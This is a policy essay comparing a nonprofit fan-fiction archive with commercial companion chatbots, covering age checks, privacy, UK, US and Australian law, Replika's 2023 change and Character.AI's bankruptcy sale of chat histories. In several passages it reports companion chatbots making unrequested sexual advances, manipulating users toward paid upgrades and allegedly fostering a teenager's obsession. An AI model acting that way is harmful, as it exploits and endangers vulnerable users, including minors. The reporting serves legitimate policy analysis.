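A site does not have to hold the documents itself, however. Of the 19 pornography services that Ofcom examined, 18 relied entirely on outside companies for their age checks, and some said they received little more than the result. AO3 could in principle do the same and never see a name, but its readers would have to trust the outside company, and a charity that runs on donations would have to pay for the checks. Many people may also refuse to be checked. In an Ofcom survey of people who had viewed online pornography,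 eight in ten were uncomfortable with using a credit card to prove their age. They were more comfortable with having their age estimated from their face or email address.

The privacy objection to age checks is weaker for companion chatbots sold by subscription, because the company already has payment details and learns little more from a credit card check. Age prediction requires no documents, but it uses software to analyze private conversations for signs of the user's age.

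The privacy objection to age checks is in one respect stronger for chatbots than for archives. A chat history contains what the person wrote, often about their own life as well as the character's, whereas a reading history shows which stories they opened. A leak that attached legal names to chats would therefore be worse than one that attached them to a list of stories. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights also says that smaller companies might be tempted to use age-check data for advertising, and notes that Character.AI's policy allowed it to share users' data with advertising partners. OpenAI said it deleted verification data as soon as a check was complete.

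These risks are a reason to design age checks carefully, rather than avoid them. A companion chatbot company could verify only the users who ask for sexual content, use an outside checker, and keep only the yes-or-no result. Courts may eventually require such limits. On 14 August 2026, according to the law blog Inside Privacy, France's Constitutional Council struck down a social media ban for under-15s, partly because the legislature had not provided privacy safeguards for the age checks the ban would require.

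The balance is different for AO3, where age verification would expose millions of adults to some risk in order to keep teenagers from stories that nobody has shown to affect them severely. Many of those teenagers would also find similar stories elsewhere. These reasons make OTW's refusal to verify ages defensible, but they don't necessarily justify the same refusal by a companion company.

### When the gate fails

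The harm that a gate fails to prevent depends on three quantities:

expected harm = minors who try × share who get through × average harm to each

Suppose that AO3's notice stops no minors and that a chatbot's age gate lets 12% of them through. If equal numbers of minors try to use each, the chatbot does more harm overall only if a sexual chat is more than about eight times as harmful to a minor as an explicit story (1 ÷ 0.12 ≈ 8.3). If the notice turns away half of the minors, the threshold drops to about four.

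Nobody can say with confidence which side of that line a chatbot falls on, but there are good reasons to expect a chat to be worse than a story. Unlike a story, a chatbot character can respond and adapt to a lonely 14-year-old, ask for secrecy or devotion, and resume the conversation the next day. Koh describes the lawsuit brought by the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who killed himself in 2024 after becoming obsessed with a Character.AI character. The suit accused the company of targeting the boy with "hypersexualised" experiences. A single case cannot establish how often chatbots cause serious harm, or how far the sexual content was responsible, but an archive has no comparable mechanism for harm.

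An age-gate error lasts longer in a chatbot than on AO3. AO3 normally shows its notice again at the next adult work, so a teenager who clicked past one notice can still turn back at the next. A chatbot that has classed a teenager as an adult may apply that decision to every conversation for months.

Unlike an archive, a chatbot company can find out from a conversation that it has misjudged a user's age. If a user with the adult setting on mentions a Year 10 maths test, the company can turn the setting off at once and ask for proof of age. The user could be a teacher or could be writing a character's lines, but an adult would lose a few minutes to a document check, whereas a 15-year-old whom the company ignores could remain in a sexual relationship with the chatbot character for the rest of the school year.

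## What the law requires of archives and of chatbots

A companion company that learns one of its adult accounts belongs to a 15-year-old may or may not have a legal duty to act, depending on the country and on what the chatbot produces. Legal duties depend largely on whether the operator is a business, whether its sexual content is text or images, and whether it hosts other people's writing or generates its own. AO3 is lightly regulated on all three counts because it is a nonprofit, its works are nearly all text, and its users write them. A typical companion chatbot resembles AO3 only in producing text, and it loses that legal advantage once it speaks aloud or sends explicit pictures.

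### Commercial or not

Texas's H.B. 1181 requires any "commercial entity" that knowingly publishes material on a website to verify that visitors are adults if more than one-third of the material is "sexual material harmful to minors". The law does not cover nonprofit archives, however explicit their stories are.

OTW, which operates AO3, relies on the same distinction elsewhere. In 2024, it wrote that a Canadian bill on sexually explicit material would not affect AO3 because AO3 is not a commercial website, and that the same was true of various proposed American laws. The Kids Online Safety Act, a bill introduced in Congress more than once, would not cover AO3 either. OTW also points out that AO3 lacks infinite scroll and recommendations, two of the features that most concern regulators.

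A company that sells subscriptions to a companion chatbot can't use this defence. Volunteers who run a chatbot perhaps could, but companies run the popular ones.

The one-third threshold is harder to apply. "Harmful to minors" is a legal standard that adapts the American obscenity test to a younger audience. Roughly, the material must appeal to a prurient interest, be patently offensive for minors, and lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value for them. An Explicit rating on AO3 does not show whether a work meets these criteria. If every Explicit work did, AO3 would have been at about 15% in 2024, below the threshold, though some Mature and Not Rated works might count too.

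The threshold is a share of a site's material, so the total amount of sexual material doesn't matter. A commercial site with 100 stories has to check ages if 40 of them meet the standard, but one with 19 million stories does not if three million do, even though that is more than a teenager could ever read.

For a chatbot, it is not even clear what to count. Suppose a service has 1,000 characters, 200 of them made for sexual roleplay. Those 200 produce half of the six million replies the service sends each month, and 40% of their replies are explicit. The service is 20% sexual if the company counts characters, 50% if it counts all replies from the sexual characters, and 20% if it counts only explicit replies (1.2 million out of six million). The company would have to check ages only under the second method.

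The Free Speech Coalition, which represents the adult industry, challenged the Texas law. American courts usually apply "strict scrutiny" to laws that restrict speech because of its content, which requires the state to have a compelling reason and use the least restrictive means available. Judge David Ezra applied this test and ruled against Texas, partly because he thought there were "more effective and less restrictive" ways to protect children, according to Tech Policy Press' *Supreme Court Ruling Shifts Ground on Online Age Verification and Free Speech*. An appeals court then upheld the age checks, but not the health warnings the law also required.

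On 27 June 2025, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Texas in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. Justice Clarence Thomas's majority opinion applied intermediate scrutiny, a more lenient test, because in its view the law "only incidentally burdens the protected speech of adults". At the time of the Court's earlier internet cases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites*, online age verification did not appear to be the least restrictive way to keep minors from explicit content. Under intermediate scrutiny it no longer has to be, so Texas did not need to prove that one-third was the best place to draw the line.

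The ruling allows states to require age checks but does not require any site to introduce them. AO3's position depends on legislators continuing to write "commercial" into their bills, and *Paxton* does not oblige them to. This may be why OTW goes to court over laws it does not expect to affect AO3. In 2025 it joined Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, and others in two briefs against state laws in Utah and Mississippi. The Utah law would make social media platforms verify ages, restrict some content for minors and monitor what users post. OTW argued that the Mississippi law would impose sweeping restrictions on the distribution of free knowledge.

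### Text or images

In the UK, nonprofit status matters much less. The *Online Safety Act 2023* has no general exemption for charities or volunteers, and its pornography duties apply to services that target British users or have a significant number of them. An exception for text protects archives there.

The Act has two sets of duties on pornography. Part 5 covers pornographic content that providers publish themselves, including through an automated tool, and section 81 requires these providers to use age verification or estimation that is "highly effective" at telling whether a user is a child. Part 3 covers search services and user-to-user services, where people can encounter what others have posted. The pornography duties in both parts exclude content that consists only of text, according to the Act and the law firm Bristows' *Age Assurance under Part 5 OSA* (2026). The exception for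 providers' own content is in section 79, and the one for users' posts is in section 61, in the chapter *Providers of regulated user-to-user services and regulated search services* (2023).

An explicit story on AO3 falls within the section 61 exception, even if it contains an emoji or appears beside the author's username. But AO3 also lets authors embed pictures, and the exception would not cover a pornographic illustration. OTW has said only that it is monitoring how the authorities interpret and enforce the Act.

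Section 79 also treats content as published if an automated tool generates it in response to a user's prompt, even if only that user can see or hear it, "no matter for how short a time". A chatbot company therefore can't argue that a private reply is not a publication, but the exception still applies if the reply is only text. A company whose one-to-one chatbot writes sexual text, with no pictures, voice or web search, thus has no duty under the Act to check that its British users are adults.

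The exception is narrow, though. If the same chatbot reads its reply aloud, the reply is no longer only text. An animated, talking character such as Grok's Ani is plainly in a different position from a chat window. Even a still portrait may fall outside the exception, because section 79 lets emoji, symbols and a GIF that is not pornographic accompany the text but does not mention other pictures. A company would probably argue that the portrait is part of the page rather than the reply.

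Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026) says the Act does not cover chatbots that let people interact only with the chatbot, do not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornographic content. In February, the Act's limited scope prevented Ofcom from investigating illegal images made by the standalone version of Grok. Ofcom could investigate the social network X, where users had shared such images, and was considering whether to investigate xAI over age checks for pornography.

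On 15 January 2026, Ofcom also opened a case under the Act against Novi Ltd, which runs Joi, a dedicated companion service where users chat with AI characters. Ofcom suspected that Novi lacked highly effective age checks and had not made a proper written assessment of children's access to the service. Joi had nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide in late 2025 and between 100,000 and 300,000 in the UK, according to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026).

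*Investigation into Novi Ltd's compliance* (2026) cites sections 12 and 36 of Part 3. Ofcom was therefore evidently treating Joi as a service where users can encounter one another's content, much like an archive, and not simply as a publisher of its own content. Part 3 also exempts text alone, so a finding on pornography would have required more than written chat. The case was still open in June and reportedly closed in July. The fact that Ofcom opened it shows that its powers extend to companion apps, but not that they extend to text-only ones.

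The text exception makes no allowance for the likelihood that a sexual chat does a child more harm than a story.

### What Parliament changed in 2026

The Crime and Policing Act, one of two British Acts that became law on 29 April 2026, lets ministers amend the Online Safety Act to deal with "illegal AI-generated content" and the use of AI services to commit serious offences (Osborne Clarke, *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime*, 2026). Ministers could use this power to bring every chatbot under duties that now apply only to some. But sexual text that is lawful to publish is not illegal content, so the power does not close the gap in protection for a 14-year-old in a sexual text chat.

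Baroness Kidron, a campaigner for children's safety online, objected to this limit in the House of Lords in March, saying that the amendment failed to address harms to children. She also pointed out that the police have no perpetrator to pursue because they do not recognise a chatbot as a person, and that the regulator has no duty to take up individual complaints (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). In April, MPs rejected a proposal to make developers of harmful chatbots criminally liable (Figueiredo, *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal*, 2026).

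The government opened a consultation on using the new power on 8 December. DCMS confirms in *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) that the proposals concern illegal content. The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and regulations are due later that year.

The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act may do more, because it allows ministers to make providers restrict children's access to whole services or particular features, whatever form the content takes. In August, Ofcom's *Open letter on reminding services of their duties under the OSA* (2026) reported that the government intended to keep under-18s off chatbot services that "primarily offer sexualised content". Such a rule could cover a text-only erotic companion. However, "primarily" raises the same counting problem as the Texas threshold, and a general companion app with an adult setting might well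 fall outside the rule.

### Host or speaker

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents American courts from treating a website as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a story on AO3 defames a real person, that person can sue the author but generally not OTW. Volunteers who correct the story's rating or link its tags have not written it, so their work should not make OTW liable.

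The protection has exceptions, including federal criminal law and intellectual property, so OTW has to defend hosts separately on copyright. In *Cox Communications v. Sony Music*, it joined a brief arguing that accusations of infringement alone should not make internet providers liable for what their users do.

The law protects a company only for information provided by someone else, and a chatbot's replies may not qualify. It treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as a provider of it. Suppose one Character.AI user writes a description of a jealous boyfriend, and another user chats with the character. The company could claim protection for the description, because a user wrote it. But the company's own model produced the character's replies, using the company's instructions, the description and the second user's messages, so the company seems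 at least partly responsible for those replies.

A company's best argument for protection under Section 230 is that its model is a neutral tool that continues what users begin. This is more plausible when an adult has written most of a scene and asks for the next line. It is much less plausible when the character makes an advance the user did not request, and less still if the company instructed the character to initiate sex. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said that it does not protect generative AI, though judges do not have to follow their view.

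As OTW reported in 2025, the US Copyright Office concluded that a prompt alone, even a detailed one revised many times, does not involve enough human creation for copyright. Authorship and liability are separate questions, but this conclusion does not help a company that wants to call the user the sole author of a chatbot's reply.

In the best-known case about a companion chatbot, Megan Garcia, the mother of Sewell Setzer III, sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, in federal court in Florida. The company asked the court to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds, arguing that the characters' replies were speech that users had a right to receive. It did not rely on Section 230 at that stage, so the case went ahead without a ruling on Section 230.

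In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. She also allowed claims that the app's design was defective, but not claims based on the ideas it expressed. The alleged defects included the app's failure to confirm users' ages.

This distinction between design and ideas matters for content settings. A parent who sues an archive over a story is complaining about what an author wrote, and American courts are reluctant to treat the ideas in a book as a faulty product. If the defendant is a chatbot company, the parent can complain about the company's own decisions, such as using a weak age gate, turning the sexual setting on by default or letting the character persist after the user said no.

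The ruling has limited authority because it was a preliminary decision by one trial judge. Character.AI and Google, another defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury or appeal court ruled on her claims. Companies still face a conflict between two defenses, because the more firmly a company claims a chatbot's replies as its own protected speech, the harder it is to describe them as someone else's information under Section 230.

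### Laws written for companion chatbots

Legislators have begun to regulate companion chatbots directly instead of waiting for courts to fit them into older categories. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, was an early example. New York's governor signed a stricter law, S9051B/A10379C, on 28 October 2026. *New York Restricts AI Chatbot Features for Minors Beginning January 1, 2027* (Silverstein, 2026) describes it in detail. Australia acted through industry codes, which eSafety can enforce with fines. In the US Senate, the GUARD Act, introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors nationwide. Its supporters will have to reintroduce it if it does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

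| Measure | Main duties | Age standard | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Disclose that the chatbot is AI where users could be misled; have a protocol for suicidal users; for minors, give break reminders and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and against telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct | The operator knows that the user is a minor | 1 January 2026 |
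| Australia's age-restricted material codes | Keep minors from sexually explicit and certain other harmful material, including in chats with AI companions | Under 18, with age assurance stronger than self-declaration | 9 March 2026 |
| New York S9051B/A10379C | Withhold twelve categories of "unsafe AI companion features" | Applies to minors and to anyone whose adult status has not been established | 1 January 2027 |
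| GUARD Act (as introduced) | Bar minors from AI companions; disclose that the chatbot is not human | Under 18, with age verification | 180 days after enactment |

California's law has a narrow clause on sexual content, which covers explicit images and direct statements that the minor should engage in sexual conduct. A written sexual scene between two fictional characters does not clearly fall under either. The clause applies only to users the operator knows are minors, which gives a company little reason to find out users' ages. If a 16-year-old claims to be 25 and never mentions school, the duties to minors may never apply.

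New York's law reverses that incentive. A company must treat users as minors until it has established that they are adults, so its duties are stricter when it doesn't know a user's age. The law covers anyone physically in New York, wherever the company is based. It also covers AI characters, roleplay tools and general-purpose chatbots that hold open-ended conversations, whatever they are called. Customer-service bots are exempt only if they cannot respond on other topics, and adult businesses have no general exemption.

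The New York restrictions cover much more than sexual content. Unless the company has established that a user is an adult, the chatbot may not suggest that it has human emotions, imply a personal relationship with the user, flatter the user or ask unprompted questions about the user's feelings. It also may not use information about the user's health, well-being or personal matters obtained more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session. If such a user mentions on Monday that her father is in hospital, the chatbot can't bring it up on Tuesday.

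These features are close to the ones that New York's earlier law used to define a companion. A company offering companionship in New York will therefore need to establish users' ages before even an ordinary friendly chat, not only when someone turns on an adult setting. Checking only people who want sexual content may still be sensible elsewhere.

As an archive of users' stories, AO3 has no equivalent duty under any of the four measures. OTW wrote in November 2025 that it did not believe Australia's Online Safety Act, as it stood, applied to any of its projects, but that the situation was still developing. The New York law could apply if OTW added a character that chatted with readers.

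Regulators can also use laws that were not written for chatbots. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the American company that makes Replika, €5 million under European privacy law. It found that Luka had lacked a proper legal basis for processing users' data, had not explained its practices adequately, and had no working age check even though it said minors could not use the app. The authority also considered the checks Luka added later deficient.

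European privacy law applies to personal data in any medium, whether or not the service makes a profit, so the exceptions for text and for noncommercial sites do not exempt a service from it. AO3 reduces its legal risk by collecting very little personal data, which a companion chatbot that remembers its user's life story cannot do.

### Free speech, privacy and the protection of children

The main free-speech objection to age checks is that they burden adults who are doing something lawful. *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, criticises the Supreme Court for holding that adults have no right to reach material "harmful to minors" without first proving their age. It also objects to the Court's use of a weaker test for burdens on speech than for bans. For an adult who will not hand over a passport to read a story, an age check has much the same effect as a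 ban.

OTW argues that when a law defines harm vaguely, sites avoid liability by removing anything a regulator might dislike, including material the law never targeted. The one-third threshold could have a similar effect, since a site just above it can avoid age checks by deleting lawful stories. OTW's privacy objection applies to everyone who has to submit to a check, including adults with no interest in sexual content. It warned that the Canadian bill, which would also have made internet service providers liable, might lead providers to reject encrypted traffic because they could not see its contents.

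Supporters of age checks start from a premise that opponents largely accept. In her dissent in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc., et al. v. Paxton, Attorney General of Texas*, Kagan (2025) wrote that "no one doubts" that distributing sexually explicit material to children can do great harm, and that children have no constitutional right to view it. She would have required Texas to pass the stricter test, but according to City Journal, which welcomed the ruling, she also suggested that the law might survive it. The magazine argues that states need room to respond as technology changes, without having to prove each time that no less restrictive method exists.

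Child-protection groups add that the exposure is already widespread. 5Rights Foundation's *Online Safety Act fact sheet* (2025) cites research by the Children's Commissioner for England in which 27% of children had seen pornography by age 11. That figure supports action on pornography sites, but it provides little evidence about explicit stories and none about chatbots.

Supporters can point to section 81 of the UK Act, which requires a provider of pornography to keep a written record of how it considered users' privacy when choosing an age check, and to publish a summary of the methods it uses. This gives users some protection, but less than a rule forcing the company to delete users' documents would.

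People disagree mostly about how much inconvenience and risk adults should bear for a given gain to children. This trade-off favours age checks more for subscription chatbots than for a nonprofit archive.

*Paxton* does not support every part of the new chatbot laws, however. The Court's reasoning depends on the fact that sexual material can be unprotected speech for minors while remaining protected for adults. This is not true of flattery or a character's claim to miss the user. If a company challenges New York's law, the state could use *Paxton* to defend age checks for explicit chats, but it would need a different argument for most of the twelve restrictions. It would most likely argue that it is regulating the design of a product rather than what anyone may say, an argument that Judge Conway allowed to proceed in Florida.

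## A public archive run by volunteers and a private chat run by a company

A law can require a company to check ages, but it can't ensure that anyone notices a wrong label, as readers do on AO3. Authors' labels may have worked as well as they have there because the stories are public or because volunteers run the site. Wattpad and FanFiction.Net help separate these explanations because their stories are also public, but companies run them.

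### How readers correct a label

AO3 does not review works that nobody has reported, so a wrong label usually lasts until a reader objects. The mildest objection is a comment on the story, which the author and later readers can see, but authors can delete comments on their own work. They have less control over bookmarks. A reader who bookmarks a story publicly can add tags and notes, including a warning that the author left out, and other readers can look them up. Anyone can also send the volunteers a confidential report, with or without an account.

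How well this works depends on how many people open the story. Suppose one in 500 readers of a mislabelled story reports it, and that readers decide independently. For n readers,

chance of at least one report = 1 − (499/500)ⁿ

If each reader has a 1 in 500 chance of reporting a story, a story with 2,000 readers has a 98% chance of being reported, and one with 50 readers has about a 10% chance. On average, the first report comes from the 500th reader, and more people open the story while the report waits in the queue. Reports therefore protect later readers only after earlier ones have opened the story, and they do little for readers of obscure stories.

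A private chat has only one reader, so at the same rate, a reply that breaks the user's limit has a one in 500 chance of being reported. The real chance may be higher, because people probably mind an unwanted scene more in a story they are helping to write. But a user who pushed for the scene has no reason to report it, and a 15-year-old who did so has a good reason not to. Some AO3 readers also don't report a mislabelled story because they like it, but another reader may still report it.

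A company can recover some of this for characters. Many people can talk to the same public character on Character.AI, so complaints about one that keeps making advances can add up until the company relabels it. But each complaint concerns a different conversation, and a moderator would have to read the user's private chat to check it. App store reviews are another substitute. Namvarpour and colleagues found 800 complaints about Replika's advances in them, although no reviewer could see what the app had written to the others.

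Wattpad is run by a company, but its moderators also act on readers' reports, so correcting labels seems to depend more on the text being public than on volunteers running the site. Who runs the site matters more for whether its rules last than for whether its labels get corrected.

### What people ask for in private

*AI Fiction in the Wild*, the June 2026 study of ChatGPT conversations by Gupta and colleagues, gives the most detailed account of the stories people ask a machine to write. The conversations come from WildChat, a dataset that the Allen Institute for AI collected between April 2023 and May 2024. The institute offered free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 through the website Hugging Face. Users did not need an account, but they had to agree twice to let researchers collect and publish what they wrote. The first release contains 573,453 conversations in English.

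The researchers first searched users' prompts for "story", "dialogue", "script" and "scene", which matched 35% of the conversations. This search was crude, since programmers also ask for scripts. They then used a word list to exclude conversations that were unlikely to be fiction. For the rest, they used o4-mini, a newer OpenAI model, to classify the first three exchanges by whether the user was asking for fiction, and whether the request was for fan fiction or sexually explicit material. They counted anything imaginative or speculative as fiction, including roleplay.

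The three researchers checked the model by labelling 300 random conversations by hand. Their labels agreed closely, and they measured the model's precision and recall against their consensus.

| Label | Conversations | Share of all | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 195,271 | 34% | 97% | 94% |
| Fan fiction | 95,450 | 17% | 94% | 85% |
| Sexually explicit | 57,724 | 10% | 84% | 69% |

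The model missed about three in ten explicit conversations and wrongly flagged some others. Correcting for both errors gives

57,724 × 0.84 / 0.69 ≈ 70,000

or about 12% of all conversations. This is a rough estimate, because a sample of 300 probably contained only a few dozen explicit conversations. The model also saw only the openings, so it would have missed conversations that became explicit later. And because it judged what users asked for, the study does not show how often ChatGPT brought up sex itself.

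About 90% of the explicit ChatGPT conversations were also fiction, in the form of stories or roleplay, which supports the comparison with an archive. Of the fiction conversations, 49% were fan fiction and 27% were explicit. That 27% is well above the 15% of AO3 works rated Explicit, but it counts requests, and one person can make thousands of them.

The researchers estimated that the dataset had about 10,000 users, and 2% of those who asked for fiction accounted for more than 80% of the fiction conversations. Fiction made up 34% of all conversations, but only 7.1% when the researchers counted one conversation per user, which is closer to what a typical user did.

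The heaviest users also repeated themselves most. Among users with at least two fiction conversations, an average of 42% of each person's opening prompts were near-duplicates of their others. The figure was 69% for the top 2% of users and 85% for the ten most prolific. One user returned more than 30 times to a story about Meredith Lexington, a news editor who travels back to the 1990s to prevent her parents' forced marriage. The user kept adjusting the plot, making a scarf magical in some versions, but left most of the prose to ChatGPT, including the dialogue ("Add some dialogues").

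### Prompts, tags and the reader who is also the writer

Gupta and colleagues compare prompts like these with tag searches. A search for a couple and "Enemies to Lovers" finds only existing stories, while a prompt can add details that no tag covers, such as new outfits for both characters. The median opening prompt for fiction was 103 words long and far more detailed than a typical set of search filters.

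An adult who writes a 100-word request for an erotic story hardly needs a label to know what it will contain. Companion app users get much less warning from what they write, because a conversation may start with "hi" and reach a sexual scene through hundreds of short messages, none of which describes the whole story.

The researchers also suggest that AI could produce a "solipsistic reader-writer", who directs a story and reads it with no one else involved. They compare this to pornography, which is also available on demand, often repetitive and usually private. Fan fiction is often repetitive too, but its readers talk to authors and to one another, and sometimes influence a story while it is still being written. In April 2025, an author who was posting a new chapter every two weeks complained on Reddit that a devoted reader had been pasting her chapters into ChatGPT to get the next instalment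 early.

If such readers become common, fewer people will read the same text, so fewer will be able to spot a bad label. The study does not show that they are common, because the researchers don't know who the users were or whether they shared their stories. Some may have been writing with friends or preparing a game.

The sample has other limits. Hugging Face is a site for people who work with AI models, so its visitors are probably more technical than most. Free access without an account may have attracted people who could not afford ChatGPT, lived where it was banned, or wanted to test its limits. Having to agree to publication may have put off people with something private to write. The models were also early ones whose replies averaged 385 words, while a typical Harry Potter fan fiction is around 20,000 words long. The study is good evidence that a few people want a great deal of machine-written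 erotica and fan fiction, but weak evidence about how many people do, and it did not cover companion apps.

### What each operator gains

AO3 runs on donations and carries no advertising, so an extra hour of reading earns it nothing and slightly raises its server costs. It loses no income when a reader turns back at the adult content notice, and it has no financial reason to recommend another story.

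A companion company needs subscribers and gains from whatever keeps them attached. KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* reports that Character.AI's legal filings describe roughly 12 million monthly users, including at least 2 million children, who spend about two hours a day on the platform. Earlier reports put the number of users above 20 million.

However, more time spent chatting also costs the company more, because it has to generate every reply. Suppose a reply costs a fifth of a cent and a subscription costs $10 a month. Someone who gets 200 replies a day then costs the company $12 a month, so the company loses money on its heaviest users. It can switch to a cheaper model or sell those users something extra, and romance and sex are obvious candidates.

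Some evidence suggests that Replika tried this. Besides the reviewers who described flirtation followed by an offer to upgrade, Namvarpour and colleagues found 21 who criticised the company's policies on sexual content. One wrote, "You used sex to sell your app and then denied it." These reviews show how users saw the sales technique, but not how much money it made. Romantic and adult companion apps earn money, but their total revenue does not show how much the sexual features add. OpenAI's investors expected little from erotica in ChatGPT. A better test would compare Replika's subscriptions before and after it removed erotic roleplay, though other changes around that time could affect the result.

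The evidence that adults benefit is also thin. Many people enjoy sexual and romantic fiction, and Gupta and colleagues cite research in which readers found the predictability of romance satisfying. Macy, in *Fandom’s lighthouse in a sea of censorship*, an essay for the free-speech group FIRE, points out that therapists use writing to help people process trauma, and that some survivors find it cathartic to write about abuse. But this evidence is about people reading or writing stories themselves, and a chatbot that takes over most of the writing may not have the same effect. Gupta and colleagues also quote users of AI story generators who call themselves addicted, including one who had just spent a week generating stories.

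This gap is a reason to be sceptical if a company cites therapeutic benefits to justify a weak age gate. It does not justify banning sexual chatbots, since adults do not have to prove that erotica is good for them before they read it.

### When sites remove adult content

An archive's labels are useful only as long as the archive keeps the stories. In 2002, FanFiction.Net stopped accepting stories with its highest adult rating and removed the ones it had. In 2012, it deleted many more that it considered too explicit for its M rating. Macy adds that the site has also banned whole genres, including stories written as scripts.

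The 2002 removals penalised authors who had labelled their stories accurately, because the site used the ratings to find stories to delete. An author who had rated an explicit story too low had a better chance of keeping it online. Accurate labelling is therefore risky for authors who expect a site to start removing adult content.

LiveJournal, a blogging site where many fans gathered, made a similar mistake in 2007. After a campaign group complained about accounts that it said promoted child sexual abuse, the company suspended hundreds of journals. It relied partly on the interests listed on profiles, so it also suspended fan fiction communities and support groups for survivors. It later apologised and restored many of the journals.

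Some fans had already proposed an archive of their own that month, partly because a commercial start-up was trying to profit from fan fiction, and the suspensions strengthened their case. According to AO3, companies often allow fanworks while they need more users, then prohibit some of them later. Its founders wanted to escape this pattern, so they set up a nonprofit that fans would fund and run themselves.

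Later removals on other sites showed that a company's partners can also force a change. Tumblr banned most adult content in December 2018, a month after Apple removed the Tumblr app from the App Store because of child sexual abuse images. According to Macy, the ban disproportionately flagged art by black creators and missed actual pornography. In July 2025 Itch.io, a shop for independent games, hid adult works from its search pages under pressure from payment processors.

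AO3 has no official app for Apple to remove and sells nothing, although it still needs a payment processor for donations. It has accepted explicit stories since it opened in 2009. AO3 is only one site, and a nonprofit's board could also change its mind, but AO3's rules have so far been more stable than the companies' rules. Companion chatbots are in much the same position as Tumblr and Itch.io because most depend on app stores, card payments or both.

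### Replika's change of February 2023

An author whose story disappeared from FanFiction.Net could post a saved copy elsewhere. Replika's users could not move their characters to another service when the company removed erotic roleplay in February 2023. They still had the same character in the app, but it now refused their sexual advances.

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas et al., 2024) compared Reddit posts and comments by Replika users before and after the change. Afterwards, users wrote more like people who had lost someone close to them, and feared that their companion would never recover. They also used terms related to mental health problems more often. Users mentioned refunds more often, expressed anger and disgust at the company, and pointed out that they had paid for the app.

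The researchers interpret these reactions as a response to a loss of identity, in which users felt the companion was no longer the same individual. If so, the sexual content mattered partly because it belonged to a relationship, and removing it may have hurt users more than removing an equally explicit story would have. The references to payment and refunds also suggest at least some people had subscribed for the romance or the sex.

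The researchers acknowledge that the comparison has limits. It shows that the language changed after the update, but not that the update caused every part of the change. People who post on Reddit about a companion are probably more attached than most users, and those who did not mind the update had little reason to post. The increase in mental health terms in posts is not a clinical measurement either.

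Turning sexual content off by default would have been a milder response to the complaints about unwanted advances. A company that has to remove the feature entirely should at least warn users first, so that the change doesn't happen in the middle of a conversation.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

On 12 October 2026, Character.AI's parent company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, an American procedure that lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its sale or reorganisation. The company's notice to users, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), warned that the platform would close if nobody made an offer to keep it running.

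KQED reports that the chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed high legal costs, the struggle to become profitable, and investors' worries about lawsuits in a sworn declaration. He told the court that 46 states and territories were investigating the company. Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that, by the company's own account, the business would have been unsustainable even without the legal problems, and that cutting the product's running costs had not saved it.

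Heavy use does not guarantee that a companion company will make money. Character.AI had millions of users who spent hours on the platform, and it still ran out of money. Because the company prohibited pornography, its failure is little evidence of whether sexual content is profitable, but it shows that a popular chatbot can disappear within a few years of its launch.

In mid-November, Character.AI chose a $10 million offer from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed the day before, as the opening bid in its bankruptcy auction. The judge made Character.AI disclose who was behind the bidder, and *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) identifies the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. On 2 December, Character.AI announced that Smirks and Pangs had won with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration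 (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Investors had valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023.

Disney, which had ordered Character.AI to stop using its characters, will separately pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. The court still has to approve both deals and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December. The company expects to complete the sales around the end of the month.

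### Who gets the chats

Smirks and Pangs is buying the brand, the apps and the AI models, along with users' accounts and chat histories. Character.AI denies that this is a sale of user data to a data buyer. It says the transfer will let people keep their characters and conversations, and that the accounts and data of users under 18 will not be transferred.

According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), 42 state attorneys general had asked the court to reject the earlier terms of the sale, which covered more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million belonging to registered minors. The chats include sexually explicit conversations, and each chat is linked to a profile, an IP address and, for users the company had flagged, a risk score. Character.AI's privacy policy had told users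 that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration".

Under the November terms, the buyer would not have had to follow that policy or honour requests to delete data. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) also reported that the privacy promises would end when the sale closed. Character.AI's December announcement describes the buyer as committed to high privacy standards but does not mention a duty to delete chats on request. The court may add conditions. At the states' urging, it had already ordered the appointment of an independent privacy ombudsman, Lucy Thompson, to advise it on the sale, according to *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026).

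Leaving out minors' accounts is an improvement, but it works only if the company knows which accounts belong to minors. If a weak age gate let a 15-year-old register as an adult and the company never noticed, the teenager's adult chats will presumably transfer to the new owner with the rest of the account.

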